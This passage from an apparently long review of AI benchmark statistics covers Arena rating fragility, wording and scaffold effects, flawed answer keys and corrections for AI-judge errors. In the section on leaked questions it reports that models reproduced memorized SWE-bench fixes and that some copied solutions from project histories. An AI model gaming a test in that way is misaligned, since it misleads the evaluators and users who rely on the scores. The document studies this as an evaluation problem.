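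Some forecasters convert the index back to hours. Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon among the systems METR measured. For a system 15 points beyond that sample, the rule implies a horizon eight times as long, but at six points per doubling it would be only 5.7 times as long. Using the rule this way also assumes that the relationship between the two scales holds beyond the lengths METR can measure.

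Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*. Claiming that AI progress is speeding up requires an interval scale, on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, and Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability provides one. In Epoch's model, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as the same gain in capability as going from 98.2% to 99.3%. The logistic formula makes these gains equal by definition, and another formula could keep the systems in the same order but space them differently.

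Claims about how fast capability is rising assume that a point near the top of the scale represents as much improvement as a point lower down. For example, Naam reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The ratio can be right for the index, but it holds for capability only if that assumption is true, and resampling the benchmarks cannot test it.

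### Arena ratings

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, shows a user two models' answers and asks which is better. It turns these votes into ratings with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a strength $R_i$. On the customary scale, the chance that users prefer model $i$ to model $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}.$$

A 10-point lead corresponds to winning 51.4% of votes, and a 100-point lead to 64%. With $N$ independent votes against an equally strong opponent whose rating we know, the standard error of a model's rating is about $347/\sqrt N$ points, or 3.5 points for 10,000 votes.

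The formula assumes that preferences are transitive. If users prefer A to B in 60% of votes, and B to C in 60%, the formula multiplies the odds and predicts that users will prefer A to C in 69%. Real preferences don't have to follow this rule. A might write better code than B, B might explain things better than C, and C might have a tone that users like better than A's.

Suppose users prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each in 60% of votes. If every pair meets equally often, all three models get the same rating, so the predicted chance of winning is 50% in every pair instead of the actual 60% for the preferred model. If A and B meet 900 times while C meets each of them 100 times, A is rated 59 points above B, with C halfway between. This order depends on how often the site pairs the models. More votes in the same proportions would narrow the intervals around these ratings, even though users'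 preferences don't put the models in any order.

### Removing two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Tamara Broderick and other researchers at MIT and IBM Research looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that in one Arena dataset, removing 2 of 57,477 votes moved first place from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview. In both of those votes, a top model had lost to one ranked 43rd or 45th.

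Upsets affect a rating more than expected results do. A loss that had only a 20% chance lowers a model's rating 1.6 times as much as a loss to an equally rated model. Suppose a model has 5,000 votes and a standard error of 5.5 points. Removing two such losses raises its rating by only about 0.3 points, so removing two votes can change the leader only if the top two models are almost level. An interval for the difference between them would normally include zero, so a reader who checked it would already know not to trust the order.

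The removal test adds information when the standard error is small. Suppose one model wins 505,000 of 1,000,000 votes against another. Its win rate is 50.5% with a standard error of 0.05 points, so its lead is ten standard errors. Removing 10,000 of its wins, 1% of all votes, produces a tie. With 10,000 votes and the same win rate, the lead is only one standard error, but erasing it still requires removing 1% of the votes. Standard errors shrink as votes accumulate because they are calculated as if all the votes came from the same process. They don't show whether a small share of careless or unusual votes decides the result, and that share need not shrink as more votes come in.

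Huang and colleagues remove the votes that matter most, so their result does not mean that losing two random votes would change the leader. Nor does it prove that the two votes were mistakes, although an AI judge rated both as atypical of what most users prefer. Broderick concludes that a model whose first place depends on two or three votes can't be expected to outperform the others consistently in use.

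On a version of Chatbot Arena with AI judges, removing 9 of 49,938 ratings changed the top-ranked model. On Search Arena, it took removing 61 of 24,469. MT-bench was much more robust, requiring the removal of 92 of 3,355 ratings, or 2.7%. The researchers attribute this to its 80 carefully written questions and expert raters.

### Reporting the best of several variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study, accused Arena of favouring large companies such as Meta and Google. According to The Decoder, these companies could test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best one, and their models received more votes than those of smaller firms. Arena's operators disputed the accusations.

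To see how large the bias from such a choice could be, suppose a company tests ten equally good variants with 1,000 votes each, so that each rating has a standard error of 11 points. The highest of ten independent normal estimates is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, which here is 17 points. A 95% interval around the highest rating contains the true value only 78% of the time.

The bias would disappear if Arena counted only votes cast after the company chose which variant to release. If Arena kept the winner's 1,000 test votes and added 9,000 new ones, the rating would be 1.7 points too high on average, with a standard error of 3.5. Private testing can also produce a real advantage. When the variants differ in quality, a company that tries ten will tend to release a better one than a company that tries two, and the advantage will persist in new votes. The rating is then accurate for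 the released model, but the lead may reflect the number of attempts as well as the company's skill. It may also reflect a variant that suits Arena's users better than it suits other people.

### Moritz Hardt on benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", and he has studied both what went wrong with them and why they drove progress anyway. In 2012, for example, an eight-layer neural network beat other methods by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark. Researchers could tell that the network was a better approach without knowing its exact error rate on all the images in the world.

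A ranking can be right even when the scores behind it are wrong. If a benchmark is easier than real use by the same amount for every system, all the scores are too high but the order is correct. The order can change if the error differs between systems, as when one company has trained on the questions or picked the best of many variants. Ordinary sampling error can also reorder systems whose scores are close. According to the note for METR, it therefore makes little sense to care whether a new model's horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

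## Experiments that change the wording or setup of a test

A statistical model can account only for variation that appears in its data. If researchers test every system with one wording of each question and one piece of software, the results cannot show how other choices would change the scores. To find out, researchers rerun tests with different wordings or software and compare the scores.

### A score with a wording effect

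Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, treat the wording of a question as a source of systematic error. For question $i$ in wording $x_i$, they write the score as

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + \epsilon_i.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the system's true performance on the question, $s(x_i)$ is how much the wording raises or lowers the score, and $\epsilon_i$ is noise that averages to zero. Classical test theory, a standard model for human exams, has no wording term. A longer version of the equation adds terms for settings, such as how random the output is, and for context, such as the instructions before the question.

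Jo and Wilson assume that wording effects average to zero over all the natural ways of asking a question. True performance on question $i$, written $\theta_i$, is therefore the average performance over its natural wordings, and the estimand is the average of $\theta_i$ over questions.

### Why the scores do not identify true performance

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it. Suppose a benchmark includes a question in only one wording, and a system answers it correctly in 80% of a very large number of runs. True performance could be 80% with no wording effect, or 75% with a wording effect of 5 points, so it is not identifiable from these runs.

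The assumption that wording effects average zero doesn't settle the matter, because untested wordings can make up the difference. Let $w$ be the share of natural requests that use the benchmark's wording, with $w$ below 1. For any small number $c$, define

$$
\begin{aligned}
\theta_i' &= \theta_i + c,\\
s'(x_i) &= s(x_i) - c,\\
s'(x) &= s(x) + \frac{cw}{1-w} \quad \text{for every other wording } x.
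\end{aligned}
$$

The expected benchmark score does not change, because $c$ cancels. The average wording effect remains zero, since it changes by $-cw + (1-w)\,cw/(1-w) = 0$. Both versions satisfy the assumption and fit the benchmark data equally well, but their values for true performance differ by $c$. The argument also applies to an item response model, although the amount to cancel varies between questions because the logistic curve is not a straight line.

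If the wordings are independent draws from the natural ones, a large benchmark still identifies the average of $\theta_i$. Some wordings make their question easier and others make it harder, and the effects average out. But Jo and Wilson point out that the same people or the same software usually write all of a benchmark's questions, so the wordings share a style. If the effects have standard deviation $\sigma_s$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

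$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\rho\,\sigma_s^2.$$

The first term shrinks as the number of questions $n$ grows, but the second approaches $\rho\sigma_s^2$. With a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of only 0.02, an error of about 2.8 points remains however many questions the benchmark has. Even independent draws from exam-style wordings would give a precise estimate only of performance on exam-style wordings, which may differ from performance on what customers type.

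### Seven models on eight tasks

Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on eight tasks. Four tasks came from LMEntry, a set of elementary language questions such as which of two words has more letters, and four came from BIG-Bench Hard, including judging causation and spotting sarcasm. Earlier researchers had written about 150 instruction formats for each task, partly by hand and partly with a language model, and human annotators had checked them. For each question, Jo and Wilson drew 20 formats at random, shuffled the answer options where there were any, and compared the average score with the score on the original wording over 20 runs.

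The score on the original wording often differed from the average over the new wordings, by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. Random variation in the answers can't explain the largest shifts. The smallest task has 146 questions, so each average covers at least 2,920 answers, and the standard error of the difference is at most about 1.3 points if the answers are independent. Some of the shift may come from the order of the options, which the shuffling also changed.

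The direction of the effect also varied between models. On the rhyming task, the original wording lowered the score of one Llama model and raised the scores of a Qwen and a Gemma model, so the errors don't cancel when the models are compared. On causal judgment, a smaller Qwen model outscored the 7-billion-parameter one with the original wording, and the smaller Gemma model outscored the larger. Averaging the scores over the new wordings reversed both rankings.

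A second measure, the average distance between a question's score in one wording and its average score over all wordings, ranged from 10 to 50 points. This is weaker evidence because each wording apparently received only one answer, scored 0 or 1. If a share $p$ of the answers to a question is right, the average distance is $2p(1-p)$. A system unaffected by wording but with a 50% chance of answering correctly would therefore also have a distance of about 50 points. Separating the effect of wording from chance requires several runs per wording.

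In what they call a preliminary probe, Jo and Wilson also tested two stronger models, GPT-4.1 (from April 2025) and GPT-4.1-mini, on movie recommendations and GPQA. GPT-4.1-mini wrote five new versions of each question, and the researchers checked that each version kept the relevant information. Rewording shifted results by about 0 to 8 points for movie recommendations and somewhat more for GPQA.

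### The clustered bootstrap and the adaptive test

To put an interval around the average over wordings, Jo and Wilson use a clustered bootstrap:

1. Average the scores for each question over its wordings.
2. Draw $n$ questions at random with replacement, keeping each question's average.
3. Average these $n$ values.
4. Repeat many times and take the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling single answers instead would make the interval too narrow, as pooling the runs did in Zhou's data. But the clustered bootstrap reuses only the wordings in the data, so if those wordings are easier overall than what users write, every resample has the same bias.

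Jo and Wilson recommend at least three wordings per question and then as many questions as the budget allows. They advise against repeating each wording, because the randomness in the answers averages out over many questions. If the questions are already fixed, they suggest a short first round to find the questions whose scores vary most, then a second round that gives those questions more wordings. Each question's number of wordings should be proportional to the standard deviation of its scores, a rule that goes back to Neyman's work on survey sampling.

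The adaptive test estimates ability instead of accuracy, using a two-parameter item response model in which question $i$ has difficulty $b_i$ and slope $a_i$. At each step, it selects the unused question that is most informative at the current ability estimate, presents it in $m$ wordings, and updates the estimate. The information from a question is $m a_i^2 P_i(1-P_i)$, where $P_i$ is the chance of a correct answer at the current estimate. For questions with equal slopes, the information is highest when $P_i$ is 50%.

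Suppose the estimate starts at 0 and the first question has slope $a = 1$ and difficulty $b = 0$. The expected share of correct answers is 0.5, and the information from 20 wordings is 5. If the system gets 14 of them right, the estimate rises by $20(0.7-0.5)/5 = 0.8$, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt5 = 0.45$. If the questions have equal slopes, the next one will have a difficulty close to 0.8. The test stops when another question would hardly reduce the standard error.

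The adaptive test needed fewer questions and separated some models that the accuracy estimates could not. Some of this precision is doubtful because the standard error formula counts 20 wordings of one question as 20 independent answers. A model that knows a fact will tend to get most of the wordings right, whatever its general ability. If answers to two wordings of the same question have a correlation of 0.3 after allowing for ability, 20 wordings are worth about three independent answers, and the calculated standard error is too small by a factor of 2.6.

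Jo and Wilson also fitted two models that estimate separate skills from the same answers. The second model added world knowledge as a skill, which markedly raised the estimates for social reasoning because the model could attribute poor movie recommendations to a lack of knowledge. The answers alone don't show which list of skills is right.

### What bias does to coverage

Suppose the normal interval has the right standard error, but the estimate is off by $b$ standard errors on average. With a standard normal variable $Z$, we can write the estimate as

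$$\hat\theta = \theta + b\cdot SE + Z\cdot SE.$$

The interval $\hat\theta \pm 1.96\,SE$ contains the true value $\theta$ when $|Z + b| \le 1.96$, which means that $Z$ lies between $-1.96-b$ and $1.96-b$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, coverage is

$$\Phi(1.96-b) - \Phi(-1.96-b).$$

With no bias, this is 95%. The table applies the formula to a test with about 80% accuracy and a wording that raises the score by 3 points.

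| Questions | Standard error | Bias in standard errors | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 0.75 | 88% |
| 250 | 2.5 points | 1.2 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 2.4 | 34% |
| 4,000 | 0.6 points | 4.7 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 7.5 | nearly 0 |

As questions are added, the estimate becomes more accurate, but its interval becomes less likely to contain the true value. The estimate's typical error (the root mean square) falls from 5.0 points with 100 questions to 3.3 with 1,000 and 3.0 with 10,000. Meanwhile, the interval shrinks around a value that is 3 points too high, so a tester with 10,000 questions is almost certain to report a range that excludes the true value. Hacking's derivation excludes this case by assuming that the setup is correct.

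Comparisons between systems become less reliable in the same way. Suppose two systems both have a true accuracy of 80%, but the benchmark's wording raises the first system's score by 3 points and leaves the second's unchanged. If the tester treats their results as independent, the first system will appear significantly better in about 39% of tests with 1,000 questions and in more than 99.9% of tests with 10,000.

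If a tester can defend an upper limit $B$ on the size of the bias, the interval $\hat\theta \pm (B + 1.96\,SE)$ has at least 95% coverage. With $B$ equal to 3 points and 10,000 questions, the interval extends 3.8 points each way, and 3 of them are for bias. The limit has to come from outside the benchmark, for example from an experiment with other wordings.

### Whether stronger models still depend on wording

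Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring. They gave seven models 12 versions of the instructions on six benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when the software scored each option by the probability the model assigned to it. When another language model marked Gemma-2's written answers instead, the standard deviation of accuracy across instructions fell from 28 points to 0.5. For the four open models, the average correlation between rankings under different instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

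Two of Hua and colleagues' results don't depend on an AI judge, which makes errors of its own. On a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based scorer that recognized equivalent expressions was about as stable as the AI judge. Human annotators also marked 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 sets of instructions, and 73% of the questions got the same verdict every time.

The wording still caused the remaining 27%, since the models ran without randomness. For Gemma-2 on GPQA-Diamond, the verdict changed at least once on 48% of the questions. Average accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change, because some new instructions turn right answers into wrong ones and others do the reverse. Such changes have little effect on an accuracy estimate, but they matter to a customer who asks a question once.

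Rigid scoring could also explain part of the 15-point shifts, because Jo and Wilson extracted answers with pattern-matching rules and very small models often don't follow a requested format. Jo and Wilson did, however, consider extraction easy for questions with a few fixed options. Hua and colleagues changed the instructions and answer format but kept the questions the same. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reworded the questions and found that two models with 7 billion parameters lost 6 to 10 points on ARC. Scores fell in every comparison, which could mean that the models had learned the original wording or that the rewording made some questions less clear.

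Several results suggest that the effect is smaller in stronger models. GPT-4.1 shifted less than the small open models. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026) reported no statistically reliable shift in the choices of any of four models on 262 reworded prompts. The prompts were about which of two things a model would attend to first, such as a watercolour painting or a dog in a waterproof coat, both out in the rain.

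Stronger models can be more sensitive to changes in wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score a robot's performance from images and a written instruction. Larger models in the same family tended to be more sensitive to paraphrased instructions. Reasoning before answering made GPT-5.1 more robust and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less robust.

High scores can also hide the effect, because a system that gets 97% right can't gain more than 3 points from better wording. A fair test of the objection needs questions that the stronger model often gets wrong. The objection is convincing for instruction changes on multiple-choice tests with careful scoring, where the shifts are often a few points or less. But even a one-point shift is a problem on a large benchmark. With 10,000 questions and 80% accuracy, it reduces the coverage of a 95% interval to 29%.

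### Prompts, scaffolds and providers

The rest of the setup can matter more than the wording. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares the choices evaluators make when they run the same benchmark. Four popular software libraries for running GPQA-Diamond use different instructions, and their default temperatures, which control how random the output is, range from 0 to 1.

| What changed | Benchmark | System | Effect on the score |
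|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature | GPQA-Diamond | gpt-oss | 74% to 80% |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5 | up to 11 points |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | Kimi K2 Thinking | up to 15 points |
| Developer's own interface or the standard one | tau-bench | MiniMax's model | 23 points |
| Provider | GPQA-Diamond | GLM-4.6 | below 40% to about 80% |

The differences between prompts and temperatures were not statistically significant, and Epoch AI saw about as much variation when it repeated the same setup. The test had only 198 questions, so these results don't rule out a bias of 3 points. Repeated runs on the same questions could detect a bias of that size. If a question's score has an average variance of 0.04 across runs, the difference between two prompts has a standard error of 2.0 points with one run per prompt and 1.0 point with four. Four runs per prompt would then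 have about an 85% chance of detecting a 3-point effect on these questions.

Scaffolds make a larger difference. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that Claude 3.7's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold, and GPT-4o's from 23% to 33.2% when one public scaffold replaced another. DeepSeek R1 scored 33% with Epoch's tools, but its developer reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. On Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a 2026 test of questions about large codebases, GPT-5.4 scored 40.8 with OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 36.3 with a simple public one. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.3 with Anthropic's scaffold and 30 with the public one.

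A common scaffold is the natural choice for comparing models under the same conditions, although it may suit some models better than others. Someone deciding which coding product to buy should test each model in the scaffold it comes with. The two comparisons have different estimands and can give different rankings. Improvements to an evaluator's setup can also make new scores incomparable with old ones. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now shows only results from the new version by default. A chart that mixed the two versions would show progress even if the models had stayed the same.

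The largest source of variation was the provider, the company that runs the model on its servers. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers and averaged four runs. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with some providers and below 40% with others, according to a chart described in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some providers returned empty answers or refused requests because of rate limits, and others cut answers off below their advertised length limit. One provider never received the setting for how much the model should reason, so performance was the same at all three settings.

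Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and scored those that still failed as wrong answers, though it does not score them this way in its published benchmark results. Counting them as wrong makes sense for a customer who depends on that provider, but not for a researcher who wants to know what the model can do. In a mixed model fitted to one provider's results, the lost answers would lower the estimate of the AI model's ability or raise the estimates of the questions' difficulty, because the data don't distinguish failures caused by an overloaded server from wrong answers to hard questions.

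Careful evaluators can still get similar scores on the same test. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its standardized runs and found that most matched closely. This is reassuring, but GPQA is a simple test that everyone has had years to implement. Epoch AI found more provider problems with newly released models, whose scores people most want to know.

### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

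A mistake in the answer key biases scores however the test is worded or set up. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in this benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics. In June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems across the four tiers and removed another 12, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar.

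We would expect that pattern if errors affect all systems alike. If a share $e$ of the problems is unanswerable and a system solves a share $\theta$ of the rest, its score is $(1-e)\theta$. With a third of the problems unanswerable, systems that solve 90% and 60% of the answerable ones would score 60% and 40%. The scores rank the systems correctly, but both are much too low, and the gap between them is 20 points instead of 30.

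Coding benchmarks have a similar problem with their automatic tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which was not in the problem description. Other tests checked for features that were also missing from the description.

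Even if all the problems outside the audit are sound, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed. A perfect programmer would therefore score at most about 84% without lucky guesses or leaked answers. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%. In 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, after examining 40 that none of the top five systems could solve.

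Leaked questions raise scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them mentioned release notes that describe a requirement the problem left out. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies over 15 turns, and all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's ID number alone. These examples prove that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores.

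Flawed problems lower a score and memorized answers raise it, so the two errors can partly cancel and leave a plausible score. Suppose 16% of the problems are flawed and a system can solve 70% of the sound ones. If it has also memorized the answers to a random 20% of all problems, it passes 76% of the sound ones and 20% of the flawed ones, for a total of 67%. An equally able system with no memorized answers scores 59%. Adding problems from the same public sources would make this 8-point difference more statistically significant, even though the two systems are equally able.

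OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and an independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15% to 24% are unsolvable. The two audits may have used different standards for a bad task. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

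### Who decides which wordings are natural

Choosing a set of natural wordings depends partly on whose requests the score should represent, whereas correcting an answer key is mostly a matter of fact. Suppose a system is right 85% of the time when questions read like an exam and 75% when they read like a hurried message. Its accuracy is 84% if nine in ten requests read like exam questions, but 77% if only two in ten do. Jo and Wilson accept that nobody can know the true distribution of wordings and that the method for generating new ones is a modeling decision.

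Using wordings closer to the natural distribution does not always reduce the bias, although they also state that it does. A benchmark may happen to use a wording on which the system performs exactly at its average, so the bias is zero. Adding more common wordings that are mostly easy would then bring the set closer to natural use but introduce a bias. A wider set of wordings still shows how much the score depends on wording, which a single wording can't.

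The people or models that write and check the paraphrases decide what counts as a paraphrase. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* had two judges review every rewrite and dropped any that either judge rejected. This preserves the prompts' meaning but may remove the awkward or ambiguous requests that real users send. The paper's finding of no reliable shift applies to prompts that passed this filter.

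A loose filter has the opposite problem. In one example that Jo and Wilson print, the original question asks whether "beer" or "wear" rhymes with "declare". The reworded version offers "bear" and "wear", which both rhyme with it. In another, the original calls an argument perfectly valid before asking whether it is valid, and the reworded version omits that misleading description. Even if the first example is only a misprint, a change in the score on such pairs could come from a change in the question.

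A tester can avoid part of the difficulty by defining the estimand as accuracy over a published list of wordings, with a stated weight for each. Anyone can check the list and recalculate the score with other weights. For a claim about a group of users, a random sample of their requests is better, because the users chose the wordings themselves.

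## Scores given by AI judges, checked against human labels

An answer key can't settle whether an essay is good or an agent handled a complaint properly, so evaluators often give such outputs to a second language model, called an AI judge, with scoring instructions. The judge's scores are measurements with errors of their own. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of these, 61 used automatic judges, some of them simple text-matching rules, to mark the answers, and only 14 of the 61 checked the judge against people.

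A judge can be consistent and still miss changes that should alter its verdict, so checking consistency is not enough. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) edited texts and had seven AI judges score them again. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should not have affected it, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have. Judges also vary from run to run. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, GPT-5-mini agreed with a human on 96.5% of 200 answers, but changed 5.5% of its verdicts when run again with the same rubric.

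### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's errors

Suppose a judge flags outputs that it classifies as failures. Let $\theta$ be the true failure rate, $s$ the share of real failures that the judge flags (its true-positive rate), and $f$ the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags (its false-positive rate). The share of all outputs that it flags is then

$$q = s\theta + f(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, named after two researchers who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

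$$\theta = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

If a judge flags 3% of a system's outputs and catches 80% of real failures, the corrected failure rate depends heavily on how often the judge flags good outputs.

| Good outputs wrongly flagged | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 1.3% |
| 3% | 0% |

With a false-positive rate of 2%, the judge flags 300 of 10,000 outputs, of which about 103 are real failures and 197 are false alarms. It misses another 26 failures. Good outputs are so common that even a small error rate on them produces most of the flags. The true-positive rate matters much less here. If the judge caught 70% or 90% of failures instead of 80%, the corrected failure rate would be 1.5% or 1.1% instead of 1.3%.

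The denominator $s-f$, known as Youden's $J$, measures how well the judge separates failures from good outputs. A judge with $J = 0$ flags both equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about the failure rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that such a judge can still have high overall accuracy. If a system is right 95% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer is also right 95% of the time, but its $J$ is zero.

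The formula can give impossible answers. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in a batch of conversations with a transaction agent, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With $q = 0$, the corrected rate is zero or negative whatever the judge's error rates are. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three human labels for estimating one of the judge's two error rates on a film dataset, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were negative. Small samples can produce such results by chance. But in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracies exceeded 100%, and 28 of those had 95% intervals entirely above 100%. Chance is unlikely to explain so many, so the estimated error rates probably did not apply to the data being corrected.

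### How uncertain error rates widen the interval

Testers have to estimate $s$ and $f$ from outputs that people have also labelled, called a calibration set. If the set contains $m_1$ failures and $m_0$ good outputs, and the judge alone has marked $n$ others, the corrected rate has approximately the variance

$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{\theta^2 s(1-s)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}\right].$$

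The first term comes from the number of judged outputs, and the other two from the calibration set. In the example with a 2% false-positive rate, suppose people have labelled 50 failures.

| Outputs marked by the judge | Good outputs labelled by people | Standard error of the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.83 points |
| No limit | 500 | 0.80 points |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.35 points |

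With 500 labelled good outputs, the normal-approximation 95% interval around 1.3% runs from below zero to 2.9%, and having the AI judge score millions more outputs would hardly narrow it. With 5,000 labelled good outputs, the interval runs from 0.6% to 2.0%. Without correcting for the judge's errors, 10,000 verdicts would give an interval of 2.7% to 3.3%, which excludes the true rate.

The correction is still needed when a judge agrees with people on every example in a calibration set. In *MemoReason* (2026), a judge that compared answers with a reference agreed with a human on all 200 examples. The paper gives a 95% lower limit of 98.2% for the judge's accuracy on both matching and non-matching answers. But each of those limits would require 200 examples of its own kind, and the paper had 200 in total. If there were 100 of each, both limits would be 96.4%. The judge's error rate on good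 outputs could then be higher than the failure rate in the example.

Another way to combine the uncertainties is to draw values of $q$, $s$ and $f$ from Beta distributions fitted to the counts, apply the correction to each draw, and take the middle 95% of the results. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) did this for the difference between two versions of a test and got an interval of −14.6 to +19.7 points, too wide to show which version scored higher. More calibration labels would narrow the interval, but it would still be valid only if the error rates in the 288 audited cases also apply to the 300 cases of interest.

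### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's average without estimating $s$ and $f$. People label a random sample of $m$ of the system's outputs, and the judge marks these as well as many others. The estimate is the judge's failure rate on the large set minus its average error on the small one:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \hat q - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j).$$

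Here $\hat Y_j$ is 1 if the judge flags output $j$, and $Y_j$ is 1 if the human does. If the judge flags 30 of 1,000 sampled outputs and humans flag 13, the judge's rate is 1.7 points too high on the sample. If the judge flags 3% of the large set, subtracting 1.7 points gives an estimated rate of 1.3%.

Rogan-Gladen and PPI rely on different assumptions. Rogan-Gladen assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the calibration set and the new outputs, but the share of failures can differ. A tester can therefore add stored examples of rare failures to the calibration set, or reuse the set for another system. PPI lets the judge's errors depend on anything, including the length or style of an output, but the labelled outputs must be a random sample of those being evaluated. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of PPI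 also require the sampling plan to be independent of earlier results, so a tester who collects more labels where the first ones seem surprising needs a different version.

A refinement called PPI++ chooses how much weight to give the judge:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar Y + \lambda(\hat q - \hat q_{\text{cal}}).$$

$\bar Y$ is the failure rate according to the human labels, and $\hat q_{\text{cal}}$ is the judge's rate on the same outputs. With $\lambda = 0$ the estimate uses only the human labels, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is ordinary PPI. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, the best weight gives a variance of

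$$\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{m}\left(1 - \rho^2\,\frac{n}{n+m}\right).$$

The table uses 1,000 randomly chosen outputs with human labels and 10,000 with only the judge's verdict. It compares the example judge with a second judge, used on a task where failures are common. The second judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good outputs.

| Method | Standard error, failure rate 1.3% | Standard error, failure rate 30% |
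|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.36 points | 1.45 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.63 points | 1.33 points |
| PPI | 0.50 points | 1.10 points |
| PPI++ | 0.31 points | 0.98 points |

When failures are common, all three corrections improve on the human labels alone, and PPI++ is as precise as about 2,200 human labels. When failures are rare, Rogan-Gladen and ordinary PPI do worse than the human labels alone. PPI++ still does better, but it is only as precise as about 1,300 human labels, because the judge's false alarms reduce its correlation with the human.

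*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. For yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best weight has the smallest possible variance. The simulations used 2,000 outputs, 1% to 10% of them with human labels, and judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time. Every correction gave intervals with coverage close to or above the stated level. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than ordinary PPI intervals. When the judge was right 60% of the time, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

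Chen and colleagues also used human votes from Chatbot Arena that compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They treated a tenth of the votes as the calibration set and hid the rest. The judges' uncorrected win rates had 0% coverage in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide on average and had about the right coverage, while those from Rogan-Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide.

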